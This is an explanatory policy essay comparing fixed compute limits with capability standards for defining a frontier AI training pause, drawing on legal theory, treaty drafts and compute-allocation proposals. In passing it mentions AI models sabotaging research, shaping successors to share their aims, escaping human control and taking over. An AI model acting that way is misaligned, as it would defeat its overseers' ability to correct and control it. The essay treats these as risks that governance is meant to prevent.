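# Defining forbidden AI training by fixed input limits or by capability standards

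## What a training pause must define, and how rules differ from standards

A training pause is a commitment or a legal duty not to carry out a defined class of AI training, for a set time or until some condition is met. It can be a treaty between states, a statute or a promise by a single company. Proposals usually target frontier models, the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, and exempt other machine learning. A hospital could still train a model to read scans, and a student could train a small language model for a course. So the text of a pause has to distinguish the training it forbids from all other training.

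Developers need that description before they start. A large training run occupies specialised chips for weeks or months and costs at least millions of dollars. A company that discovers halfway through that its run is unlawful has wasted the money and may already hold the model the pause was supposed to prevent. Regulators, competitors and foreign governments also need the description so they can check whether others are complying. A party that keeps a promise to stop falls behind one that breaks it in secret, so if nobody can check, each party has a reason to suspect the others and carry on training.

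A policy working group that California's governor convened in 2024 faced a milder version of this problem when it studied which AI models a state law should cover. Its draft report gave three criteria for judging a threshold: when someone can determine whether a model crosses it, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether an outsider can verify the result. Commenting on that draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed with all three criteria and proposed four more.

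### How developers build and test a model

Most frontier models are large language models, and developers build them in stages. In pretraining, a developer chooses the model's architecture, gathers a huge amount of data, mostly from public sources, and runs a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers (weights) until it predicts text well. Through this process, the model develops general abilities that nobody programmed individually. Researchers track progress by measuring the loss, which is the model's prediction error on data held back from training. Perplexity, which one proposal would cap, expresses the same quantity on another scale.

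Post-training covers the later stages, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of particular tasks, teach it to use tools, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks score highly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes these steps as needing far less computing power than pretraining. That was a fair description of models of GPT-4's generation, but developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. A pause that covered only pretraining would now miss a good part of what makes a model capable.

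Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The article compares it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would reach 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. There is no agreed standard for what to count, and most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, so the text of a pause would have to specify which operations count.

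Capability tests measure what the finished model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Around the time of GPT-4's release, a common one was MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Developers also gave their models school and professional exams written for people. Other tests check for dangerous skills, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one score.

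Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Test results improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for near misses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is how often it crashes. This matters for a pause because, on either view, a developer who knows how much compute a run will use does not yet know everything the model will be able to do.

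### Content fixed before the act, or after it

Lawmakers outside AI have long faced a similar choice. A road authority can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, or it can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed and leave the police and courts to decide what was reasonable in each case. Legal theorists call the fixed limit a rule and the duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard.

Economists of law mostly use Louis Kaplow's definition of the difference between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defined the difference entirely by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in an encyclopedia entry titled *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrated this with water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water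 supply. A standard might forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

In that entry, Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree, which depends more on what people can foresee than on the wording. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, the vague law works almost exactly like a list. Likewise, "no dangerously capable model" would work much like a rule if every developer knew which tests the assessor would run and what score would fail. Kaplow also separated when a law's content is set from how precise it is. Rules can be subtle and standards crude, contrary to what people tend to assume. A tax code is a body of rules far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. A limit on training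 compute could also carry a long schedule of exceptions, and an expert panel with two weeks and little evidence could apply a capability standard very roughly.

Kaplow built on older work. Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) treated the precision of law as a matter of costs and benefits. Colin Diver adapted their list of costs to government agencies' regulations in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), which uses the example of an official deciding when commercial pilots must retire. The official could ban flying after the sixtieth birthday, ban flying by anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, or publish tables that combine factors such as age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure and eyesight to determine which pilots must stop flying.

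Diver compared these wordings on three qualities. A transparent wording uses terms that everyone understands in the same way, an accessible one is easy to apply to a real case, and a congruent one produces the outcomes that the policymaker wanted. The birthday rule is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may keep a few unsafe ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" states the aim fairly directly, but officials will interpret it differently. The tables might sort pilots well but would be hard to apply. Adding exceptions is not an easy solution either. If robust sixty-year-olds may go on flying, someone has to define "robust", and the possible definitions are either vague ("reasonably healthy") or irrelevant (able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes).

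Diver argued that vague wording produces its own errors, because the people who apply it misread it. Making the wording precise may only replace mistakes in applying the rule with mistakes in drafting it. So anyone who objects that a compute limit will misclassify some models has to show that a panel of assessors would misclassify fewer.

Frederick Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* argues that the drafting mistakes never quite go away because rules rest on generalisations, and generalisations have exceptions. In a review of the book, DeCew describes the claim that driving over 55 miles per hour is hazardous as over-inclusive, because it covers some safe driving. The ban on drinking under 21 is under-inclusive to the extent that some people over 21 cannot drink responsibly either. A speed limit can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, since it catches a careful driver doing 60 on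 an empty road and misses one doing 50 in thick fog. A compute limit can have the same two faults. It would block the training of an enormous model that only forecasts the weather, but permit that of a smaller model that learns from the outputs of a much stronger one, a technique called distillation.

Schauer does not think such mismatches make a rule defective. In his account, a rule is a rule because it is entrenched, meaning that it controls the decision even where its purpose would favor a different one. The driver doing 60 on the empty road still gets a ticket. If the police let off everyone who had been driving safely, the speed limit would become a duty to drive safely, and people would argue over what counts as safe. Anyone who writes a pause as a rule must be willing to stop a very large training run even in the hard case where the developer has good evidence that the run is harmless.

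### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Kaplow's best-known result is that the more often a law will be applied, the stronger the case for a rule over a standard. Most of the work of making a rule comes at the start, when lawmakers commission studies and decide where to draw the line. After that, a developer or a judge only has to look up the answer. A standard takes little effort to write, but everyone who has to follow or apply it must work out what it means.

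If a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S to write and s to apply, then after n cases the rule has cost R + rn and the standard S + sn. The rule is cheaper once n exceeds (R − S)/(s − r). For example, a rule that costs 10 to write and 1 per case breaks even with a standard that costs 2 to write and 3 per case after (10 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 4 cases, when each has cost 14. The standard is cheaper after three cases, at 11 against 13, and the rule is cheaper after ten, at 20 against 32.

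Kaplow applied the point to waste disposal. Dry cleaners and garages are numerous and small, and few could study the effects of their fluids themselves, so the law should specify how to dispose of those fluids. Writing such a rule for a substance that hardly anyone uses may be wasted effort, since the situation it covers may never arise.

A ban on frontier training would raise many cases, unlike a rule for the rare substance, even though only a few companies carry out the largest runs, and each does so only a few times a year. A "case" in this model is any occasion on which someone has to decide whether the law covers what they are about to do, and Kaplow warned against counting only the disputes that reach a court. Under a ban on "dangerously capable" models, a university laboratory or a start-up with a mid-sized run has to ask whether the ban applies to it. There are many more developers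 of that kind than frontier companies, and a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP would let them settle the question with a short calculation.

The rule may also go out of date. Suppose AI methods change so fast that officials have to rewrite it after every three cases, at the full cost of 10. Then its total cost never falls below the standard's. If each revision costs only 3, the rule is cheaper by the sixth case, at a total of 19 against 20 for the standard. Kaplow thought people generally overstate this problem, since tax and environmental rules change often and still give useful guidance between revisions. For a pause, the case for a rule depends a good deal on whether officials can revise the numerical limit cheaply.

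This calculation leaves out the harm from mistakes, which for frontier training probably far exceeds the other costs. If letting one dangerous model through does 1,000 units of harm, in the same invented units, then a form of law that lowers the chance of such a miss by one percentage point is worth an extra 10 in every case, as much as the entire cost of writing the rule. With harm on that scale, the choice between the two forms should depend on which makes fewer of the worst errors rather than on drafting costs, and the break-even formula doesn't measure those errors.

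Diver's advice on errors could support either a standard or a rule for frontier training. Where misclassification would do serious harm, Diver favoured flexible or intricate tests, citing the US Supreme Court's objections to rigid death-penalty statutes. Where the conduct is harmful and easy to hide, as with overfishing or the unsafe transport of dangerous chemicals, Diver expected highly transparent rules, because they are easier to enforce and leave would-be violators less to gain from evasion. Frontier training has some of both features, since a wrong decision could be irreversible and a developer might hide a run by splitting it across sites or presenting it as ordinary commercial work. A drafter will therefore lean towards a standard if mostly worried about honest misjudgement, and towards a rule if mostly worried about cheating.

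An ordinary standard works through the threat of a penalty after the act, such as a fine for careless driving. If a model causes harm that nobody can undo, or harm larger than any company could pay for, a later penalty would not repair it, and the threat of one may not have deterred much either. A capability standard in a pause would therefore need an assessor who decides before the run begins, or at checkpoints along the way, which makes it more a licence than a prohibition. Kaplow observed that with licences and injunctions, the difference in timing between rules and standards may disappear, since the ruling comes before the conduct has its effect. The remaining choice is whether to decide once for a whole class of runs or separately for each run.

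Diver observed that agencies tend to use vaguer tests for licences than for outright bans, and thought this reasonable. Licensing decisions are few and large, the tests are addressed mainly to officials, and applying them requires predictions about complicated matters. Approving a frontier training run fits this description fairly well, but the prediction is harder than usual. An assessor who must decide before training starts has only a plan to examine, whereas someone licensing a pilot can examine the pilot.

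### What the cost model leaves out

Kaplow and Diver wrote about legal systems with one lawmaker and working courts, but two states that sign a pause may have no court in common. If the treaty forbids "dangerously capable" models, each government will apply those words to its own companies, and each has an incentive to read them narrowly at home and broadly abroad. Within one country, precedent would ease this problem over time, because successive judgments settle what the words mean. Kaplow described this as partly converting a standard into a rule. Between states without a shared court, nobody can issue those judgments. A numerical limit at least narrows disputes to questions of measurement, provided that inspectors can make the measurements.

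Unfortunately, the number is also harder to agree on. Diver pointed out that a precise rule gets harder to write as more people must consent to it and as their values diverge, so large bodies tend to choose open wording and postpone the disagreement. Treaty negotiators are an especially large and divided group, so they have strong reasons to settle on a vague phrase, even though vague phrases are hardest to enforce in a treaty.

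The simple model also assumes that people do not plan around the law. Kaplow conceded that precise law can backfire where evasion is the main worry, as in taxation, because people who know the exact limit can stop just short of it. A developer facing a limit of 10^25 FLOP can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A vaguer limit might make the same developer keep a wider margin. But vague wording can also be abused, because it gives power to whoever interprets it. A government could find that a company it dislikes is "dangerously capable" while its favourite is not. Kaplow left that concern to writers such as Schauer, who study rules partly as a way to restrain officials.

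*From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, applies this theory to frontier AI. It treats the choice between rules and standards as a spectrum and advises regulators to begin with broad principles, supervise closely how companies follow them, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. This advice rests on the paper's stated assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It suits a duty to develop AI safely better than it suits a pause, which requires companies to refrain from something and so gains little from their inventiveness about how to comply. The approach also depends on close supervision, so parties to a treaty would have to create a supervisory body before they could begin with principles.

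### Inputs or results, fixed or judged

People often conflate two questions when they argue about how to define a training pause. The first is whether to limit what goes into training, such as compute, chips or time, or what comes out, such as the finished model's abilities. The second is whether to fix the limit in advance or have someone judge each case. Either answer to the first question can be combined with either answer to the second, so there are four kinds of definition.

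| | Fixed in advance | Judged case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Line drawn on inputs | "No run above 10^25 FLOP" | "No large-scale training" |
| Line drawn on results | "No model above a set index score" | "No dangerously capable model" |

Most of the debate compares the top left of the table with the bottom right, an input rule with a capability standard. Because the two differ in both respects, it is easy to credit one feature with the merits of the other. One argument for a compute limit is that a developer can work out the figure before the run starts. This favours inputs over results, so it also lends some support to "no large-scale training". Another argument is that everyone can see where the line is. This favours a fixed line, which a ban on models above a set index score provides equally well. The objections to a compute limit divide in the same way. The complaint that compute is a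 poor guide to danger does not apply to the index score. The complaint that any number goes out of date applies to both, though perhaps not equally, since an index score still rises when better algorithms improve ability without extra compute.

Both neglected combinations have weaknesses. A ban on "large-scale training" has a vague boundary, and scale is only a proxy for danger. The ban's main attraction is that developers can't aim for a point just under the limit. A fixed limit on an index score is clear and closer to what people fear, but the score can be measured only once there is a model to test. A cap on perplexity falls into the same category.

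A compute limit is closer to a limit on engine size than to a speed limit. A speed limit sets a number for the dangerous conduct itself. An inspector can check an engine's size while the car is parked, but it is only a loose guide to how fast anyone will drive. The speed-limit comparison, which both sides of the AI debate find natural, is therefore slightly misleading.

### Four tests for a definition

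Drafters can most conveniently compare candidate definitions from different parts of the table by using the list that Arnold and Bernardo submitted to the California working group in April 2025. They proposed that anyone defining the models a law covers should consider risk-tracking, resilience to circumvention, clarity and flexibility. They wrote the comments in their own names, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, published them.

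Risk-tracking is how closely the measured quantity follows the danger the policy addresses, which is similar to what Diver called congruence. Arnold and Bernardo considered training compute a decent proxy because the models with the most compute are generally the most capable and the most likely to show unexpected abilities. They accepted that capability, or risk itself, would track the danger better, but said that both are harder to define and measure.

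Resilience to circumvention is how hard it is to game or evade the measure. They judged training compute difficult to evade because a developer who uses less of it also gives up capability. They worried most about distilled and derivative models, which can perform about as well as a covered model with far less training compute of their own.

Arnold and Bernardo defined clarity as how confidently a developer can predict whether the law applies, and how quickly a regulator can clear up doubts. Compute does well by this definition because developers usually know the order of magnitude of their own runs, though questions remain about who counts the operations and how. Arnold and Bernardo granted that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but observed that governments set speed limits even though nothing special separates 65 miles per hour from 66.

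Flexibility is whether the definition stays accurate over time, either by adjusting itself or by being easy for officials to change. This was compute's weakest result. They expected any compute threshold to become obsolete by default as algorithms improve and as developers gain more from the computing a model uses while answering, so they pressed for regular updates within limits set by statute. One of their sample clauses would confine updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that materially raise a named risk. That wording is itself a standard, because although developers would face a fixed number, the official revising it would have to judge which models are advanced or risky enough to count.

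The working group's final report, in June 2025, took the same position for the time being. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), it described training compute thresholds as possibly the "most attractive option" for policymakers. The report and the comments concerned which developers should take on duties such as reporting and testing, not a ban, so a harmless model above the threshold would only mean some paperwork for its developer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly recommends compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. Under a pause, a harmless model above the threshold would never be trained, so a threshold that tracks risk poorly would do much more harm than in California.

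## The case for a fixed limit on training inputs

People who want to define a pause by a fixed input limit mostly accept that compute is only a rough guide to danger. They favour the limit because a developer can calculate a run's compute before starting it, an inspector can check the figure without examining the model, and the same limit applies to every company and country. In a pause between rivals, they think these advantages matter more than tracking the risk more closely.

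*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for a fixed limit on timing. It argues that governments have to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Once the model exists, they must control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Before training, an assessor has only a plan to examine, but can calculate the run's compute from it.

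### Six properties of training compute

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, listed six properties that make training compute useful to regulators. Five overlap with the tests from the California debate. Compute tends to rise with risk, is easy to calculate, and is known to developers before training. Developers can't easily cut it without weakening the model, and outsiders can verify it, which Heim says they can do without learning trade secrets. The sixth is that the most expensive models use the most compute, so a threshold applies to rich companies and spares small ones.

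The properties that concern calculating, predicting and verifying compute apply equally to a ban, but the link between compute and risk has to be closer for a ban than for a filter. Heim wanted compute to serve as a first trigger and had reservations about making it the sole measure, though fewer where the threshold is high and the burden on developers is low. A ban is about as heavy a burden as a regulator can impose, so anyone who cites Heim's list in support of a compute-based ban is going further than Heim did.

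Supporters also argue that a fixed limit leaves officials little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, argues that a compute-based slowdown would apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government could not use it to punish one it disliked. A company might still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but this is easier to expose than a biased judgement about risk, because the company either exceeded the limit or didn't.

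The same rule can burden some companies more than others, and negotiators will know this when they argue over where to set the limit. A cap on the size of a training run does not constrain a company that could never afford to exceed it. A company with many customers can easily meet a requirement to use most of its compute to serve them, but one with few customers might have to leave chips idle.

### Counting the operations

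The compute used in a training run is the product of three quantities:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × time in seconds

Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, but training uses only 40% of this capacity because the chip spends the rest of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The useful rate is then 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 29,000 chip-days, so 1,000 chips would finish in about 29 days and 10,000 chips in about three.

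Heim assumed, optimistically, that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, costs $1.80 an hour. At that price, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.25 million in computing, excluding salaries and failed experiments, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $125 million on the same assumptions, which few organisations can pay. Whether a compute limit has Heim's last property, sparing small developers, therefore depends on where the drafters set it.

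An inspector needs purchase records, serial numbers and access to the building to check the number of chips. Electricity use is a helpful cross-check, since undeclared chips still draw power. It is harder to establish that no chips at another site contributed to the same training run.

The useful rate is harder to determine from outside. Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, but only the developer's own logs show how much of that speed went into useful work. An inspector without those logs can assume the chips ran at their peak, but then the 1,000 chips in the example could have performed up to 2.5 × 10^24 operations in 29 days, well above the 10^24 they actually performed. To prove compliance from the hardware alone, a developer would have to stop after about 11,600 chip-days, leaving 60% of the permitted compute unused, so most developers would presumably rather show their logs. The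 inspector also has to know which number format the run used, because many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers.

To check how long a training run lasted, the inspector can look at job schedules or a cloud provider's bills. Those records must show that the chips worked on a single run throughout and that the developer did not later resume training from a saved copy. Heim pointed out that cloud companies can monitor total usage without seeing a customer's data or model design, so outside verification looks more feasible for compute than for capability.

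Developers can also calculate compute from the model's design, the method Heim recommended. For a standard language model, a common approximation is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP. If this figure differs greatly from the hardware count, someone has miscounted or hidden something.

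Neither method settles which operations count. Heim advised counting only pretraining, because developers and customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would not want to file a report each time. Given the growth of reinforcement learning, that advice suited a reporting duty in 2024 better than it would suit a pause today. Heim worried less about small measurement errors, since compute grows by orders of magnitude between model generations. A 20% error could matter to a developer just below the limit, but it would not hide a run ten times too large.

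### A treaty built around a number

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would mainly impose a global compute cap, banning the development of any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing. A 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds numbers and a system of inspection. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the agreement.

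The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training new models on the scale of some released in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download the weights of both, and people could go on using existing models like these.

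A limit on chips supports the limit on training. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the rate in the worked example, 16 chips would take nearly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but about 18 days to reach 10^22. The chip limit therefore makes it very slow to break the outright prohibition with one small hidden cluster, but does little to stop an unapproved mid-sized run. Faster chips or less precise arithmetic would shorten both times.

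Parties would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would work, because each of the two leading powers would assume the other was hiding chips. They propose combining supply-chain records, power monitoring, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access, and would first establish whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. These measures are intrusive, but they mostly concern objects that are expensive, specialised and made by few suppliers.

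The draft treaty would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence as well as compute, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. In the middle tier, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, perhaps from a list. Such a list would be a rule, but the draft's wider ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI" is a standard, and someone would have to use judgement to decide which research papers and experiments it covers.

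### Capping the compute spent on research

A limit on each training run leaves a company free to do any number of small experiments. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI policy, considers such research central to any slowdown. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Stein-Perlman objected to pausing by restricting which models developers may create. A company that stops at a capability limit can keep looking for better ways to train. When the limit ends, or when a rival steals the methods, it can apply everything it has learned at once. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research.

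Stein-Perlman aimed this argument at limits on capability, but it applies equally to a compute limit on individual training runs. A company held to 10^24 FLOP per run could spend years improving its algorithms in smaller runs, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too. A cap on research compute would slow the accumulation of these improvements but not stop it. The argument supports limiting the inputs to research, whatever else a pause limits.

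In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out the accounting for such a cap. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used, the person or account responsible and, for research jobs, the code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

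*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* gives an illustrative example in which a company without a cap puts 64% of its compute into capability research, 19% into serving customers and the rest into safeguards, other research and idle capacity. In a companion post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027. Under this cap, the company could use the rest of its compute for customers or safety work.

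Unlike a cap on a quantity, a cap on a share allows more compute as the total grows. If the company in the example doubled its total compute every year, then after about two years 15% of the total would be as much compute as the 64% it uses now. Officials would have to lower the percentage, or set the limit in chip-hours, to keep research compute from growing back to its current level.

Defining capability research also requires judgement. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and admit that they cannot define the category precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They choose a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and for outside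 users. In doubtful cases, they would still rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

This makes auditing harder than counting chips. Dean and Larsen think their basic accounting method would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, and estimate that additional checks could hold the error to about 6%. Even so, the auditor answers a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous. The auditor examines records of work already done, and a second auditor can check the same logs.

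### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project pursues the same goal by setting minimums for permitted uses. Frontier companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for developing capabilities. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause, since companies would have to idle any chips that weren't serving customers.

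The customer minimum needs extra rules, because a company could otherwise have an outside firm use its models to generate training data, count this as customer use and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. It would rely on auditors with extensive access, and on whistleblowers, to catch violations.

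To avoid deciding which research is really about safety, the proposal would have companies publish by default the results and code of all work done with the compute set aside for the safety minimum. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. The auditor mainly has to check whether the company published the work, which is much easier than judging whether the work made AI safer.

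Companies may keep their best models and code out of safety experiments that they have to make public, which may make the research less useful. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would allow some redactions and start the minimum at around 5%, raising it towards 25% only if the work advanced safety without advancing capabilities too much. Officials would also adjust the shares in response to measured capabilities, so the limits would be fixed when a company planned its work but could change later.

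*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some theoretical support for committing to a share early. It models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules that Gan tested, committing before anyone knew how productive safety research would be had little disadvantage, unless safety work also advanced capabilities. The publication requirement addresses that exception.

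Gan's results give a reason to question the 70% minimum for customers' compute. In the baseline version of the model, taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That was within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cut capability research. However, the model limits how long anyone may delay each new capability, so it provides little evidence about a long pause and doesn't justify leaving capability research alone.

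### Limits measured in time

A drafter can also limit how soon companies use new models. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing a model to do or assist with AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. A training date is easy to record, and auditors would check what each newer model was doing. The rule would restrict companies most when progress was fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be much weaker than the newest one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The public would probably use new models before companies used them internally for research, which would give society more time to respond.

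elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged compute caps about as good as delays of this kind, or slightly better. They thought the best policy would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has its main benefits later. They were unsure enough to recommend whichever was more politically feasible.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted two limits of its own in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier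 model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry and may lengthen Anthropic's own.

Neither measure is a general pause, which Amodei (2026) called infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Both measures rely on judgment as well as rules. Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, so the company will judge when the delay should end. The waiting period Amodei proposes for legislation would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and an official would have to decide which models those are.

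*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much delay these measures would cause. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran that group's model themselves for the estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep observing the waiting periods as AI takes over more of the research.

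| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
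| 15% cap on capability research | About a year to rapid, AI-driven progress (Larsen and Dean) |

These figures are uncertain, and since they all come from one research group or its model, their agreement is weak evidence. The ordering still makes sense. Postponing a pretraining run lets the rest of a company's research continue, and Lifland thinks the model understates the effect only slightly. Gould and Bostock explain that during a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. A cap on research compute, by contrast, restricts nearly everything the company does to improve its models. Amodei may well be right that six weeks is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but how much a delay hurts one company in a race is a poor measure of how much extra time it gives everyone else.

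Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has kept such a promise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the six weeks and the chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway. An audited account of its compute could show whether this was true. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research inputs needs such an account, including limits expressed in days. Otherwise a company can obey the limit on the chips that auditors see and ignore it on the others.

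### What supporters concede

Supporters acknowledge that these limits could also catch work that is not dangerous. The AI Futures Project calls its compute shares and its nine-month rule imperfect proxies for lowering risk. It also concedes that a constant share would cause most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is less useful than it would be later. In principle it would prefer a well-run system that limits risk directly, but it worries that such a system would take longer to prepare and be easier for governments to abuse.

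Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft agreement as best guesses that need further study, and accept that the agreement would forgo some beneficial AI. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they think setting it too high could lead to human extinction. The draft would forbid a laboratory from using 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a general language model for languages that existing systems handle badly, even if every expert who looked at the plan thought it harmless. The draft does protect application-specific work, such as self-driving cars, from its research restrictions. Extending that protection to large training runs would save some harmless projects, but someone would have to decide which projects qualified, and developers would have a reason to describe general models as specialised ones.

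A limit can be allowed to stop more harmless work if it will last only a short time. Larsen and Dean expect their cap to delay rapid AI-driven progress by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to build something more durable, possibly the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That treaty might last for decades, and over that time a crude limit that is tolerable as a one-year emergency measure would stop a great deal of useful work.

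## The case for judging capability or risk

Supporters of a capability standard think a developer should be free to train a very large model if it has good evidence that the model would be harmless. They worry about models that could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, so they would forbid those models and have an assessor decide which training plans would produce such a model.

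### Why capability or risk may be the better test

Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that laws based on training compute measure the wrong thing. They compare experienced drivers taking big Ford pickups down a narrow street at 10 mph with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 mph. The Fiats are more dangerous even though the pickups are more powerful. Similarly, smaller AI models sometimes match larger ones, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, and a small system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one confined to a laboratory. Strict compute thresholds could also hold back large models for climate science or public health. An assessor judging each model's abilities could stop the efficient small model and clear the large climate model.

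This argument is weaker for a pause than for ordinary regulation. Many of the harms on Frazier and Reddie's list, such as biased or invented answers, come from models far below the frontier, which a pause would leave alone. They accept compute as a rough proxy for capability in areas such as autonomous scientific discovery and synthetic biology, which are closer to what a pause is for. They would also judge a system by its training data and intended use, but nobody can be sure before training how people will use a general-purpose model. In their own example, both groups of drivers face the same speed limit, which supports regulating conduct instead of equipment but is still a fixed number.

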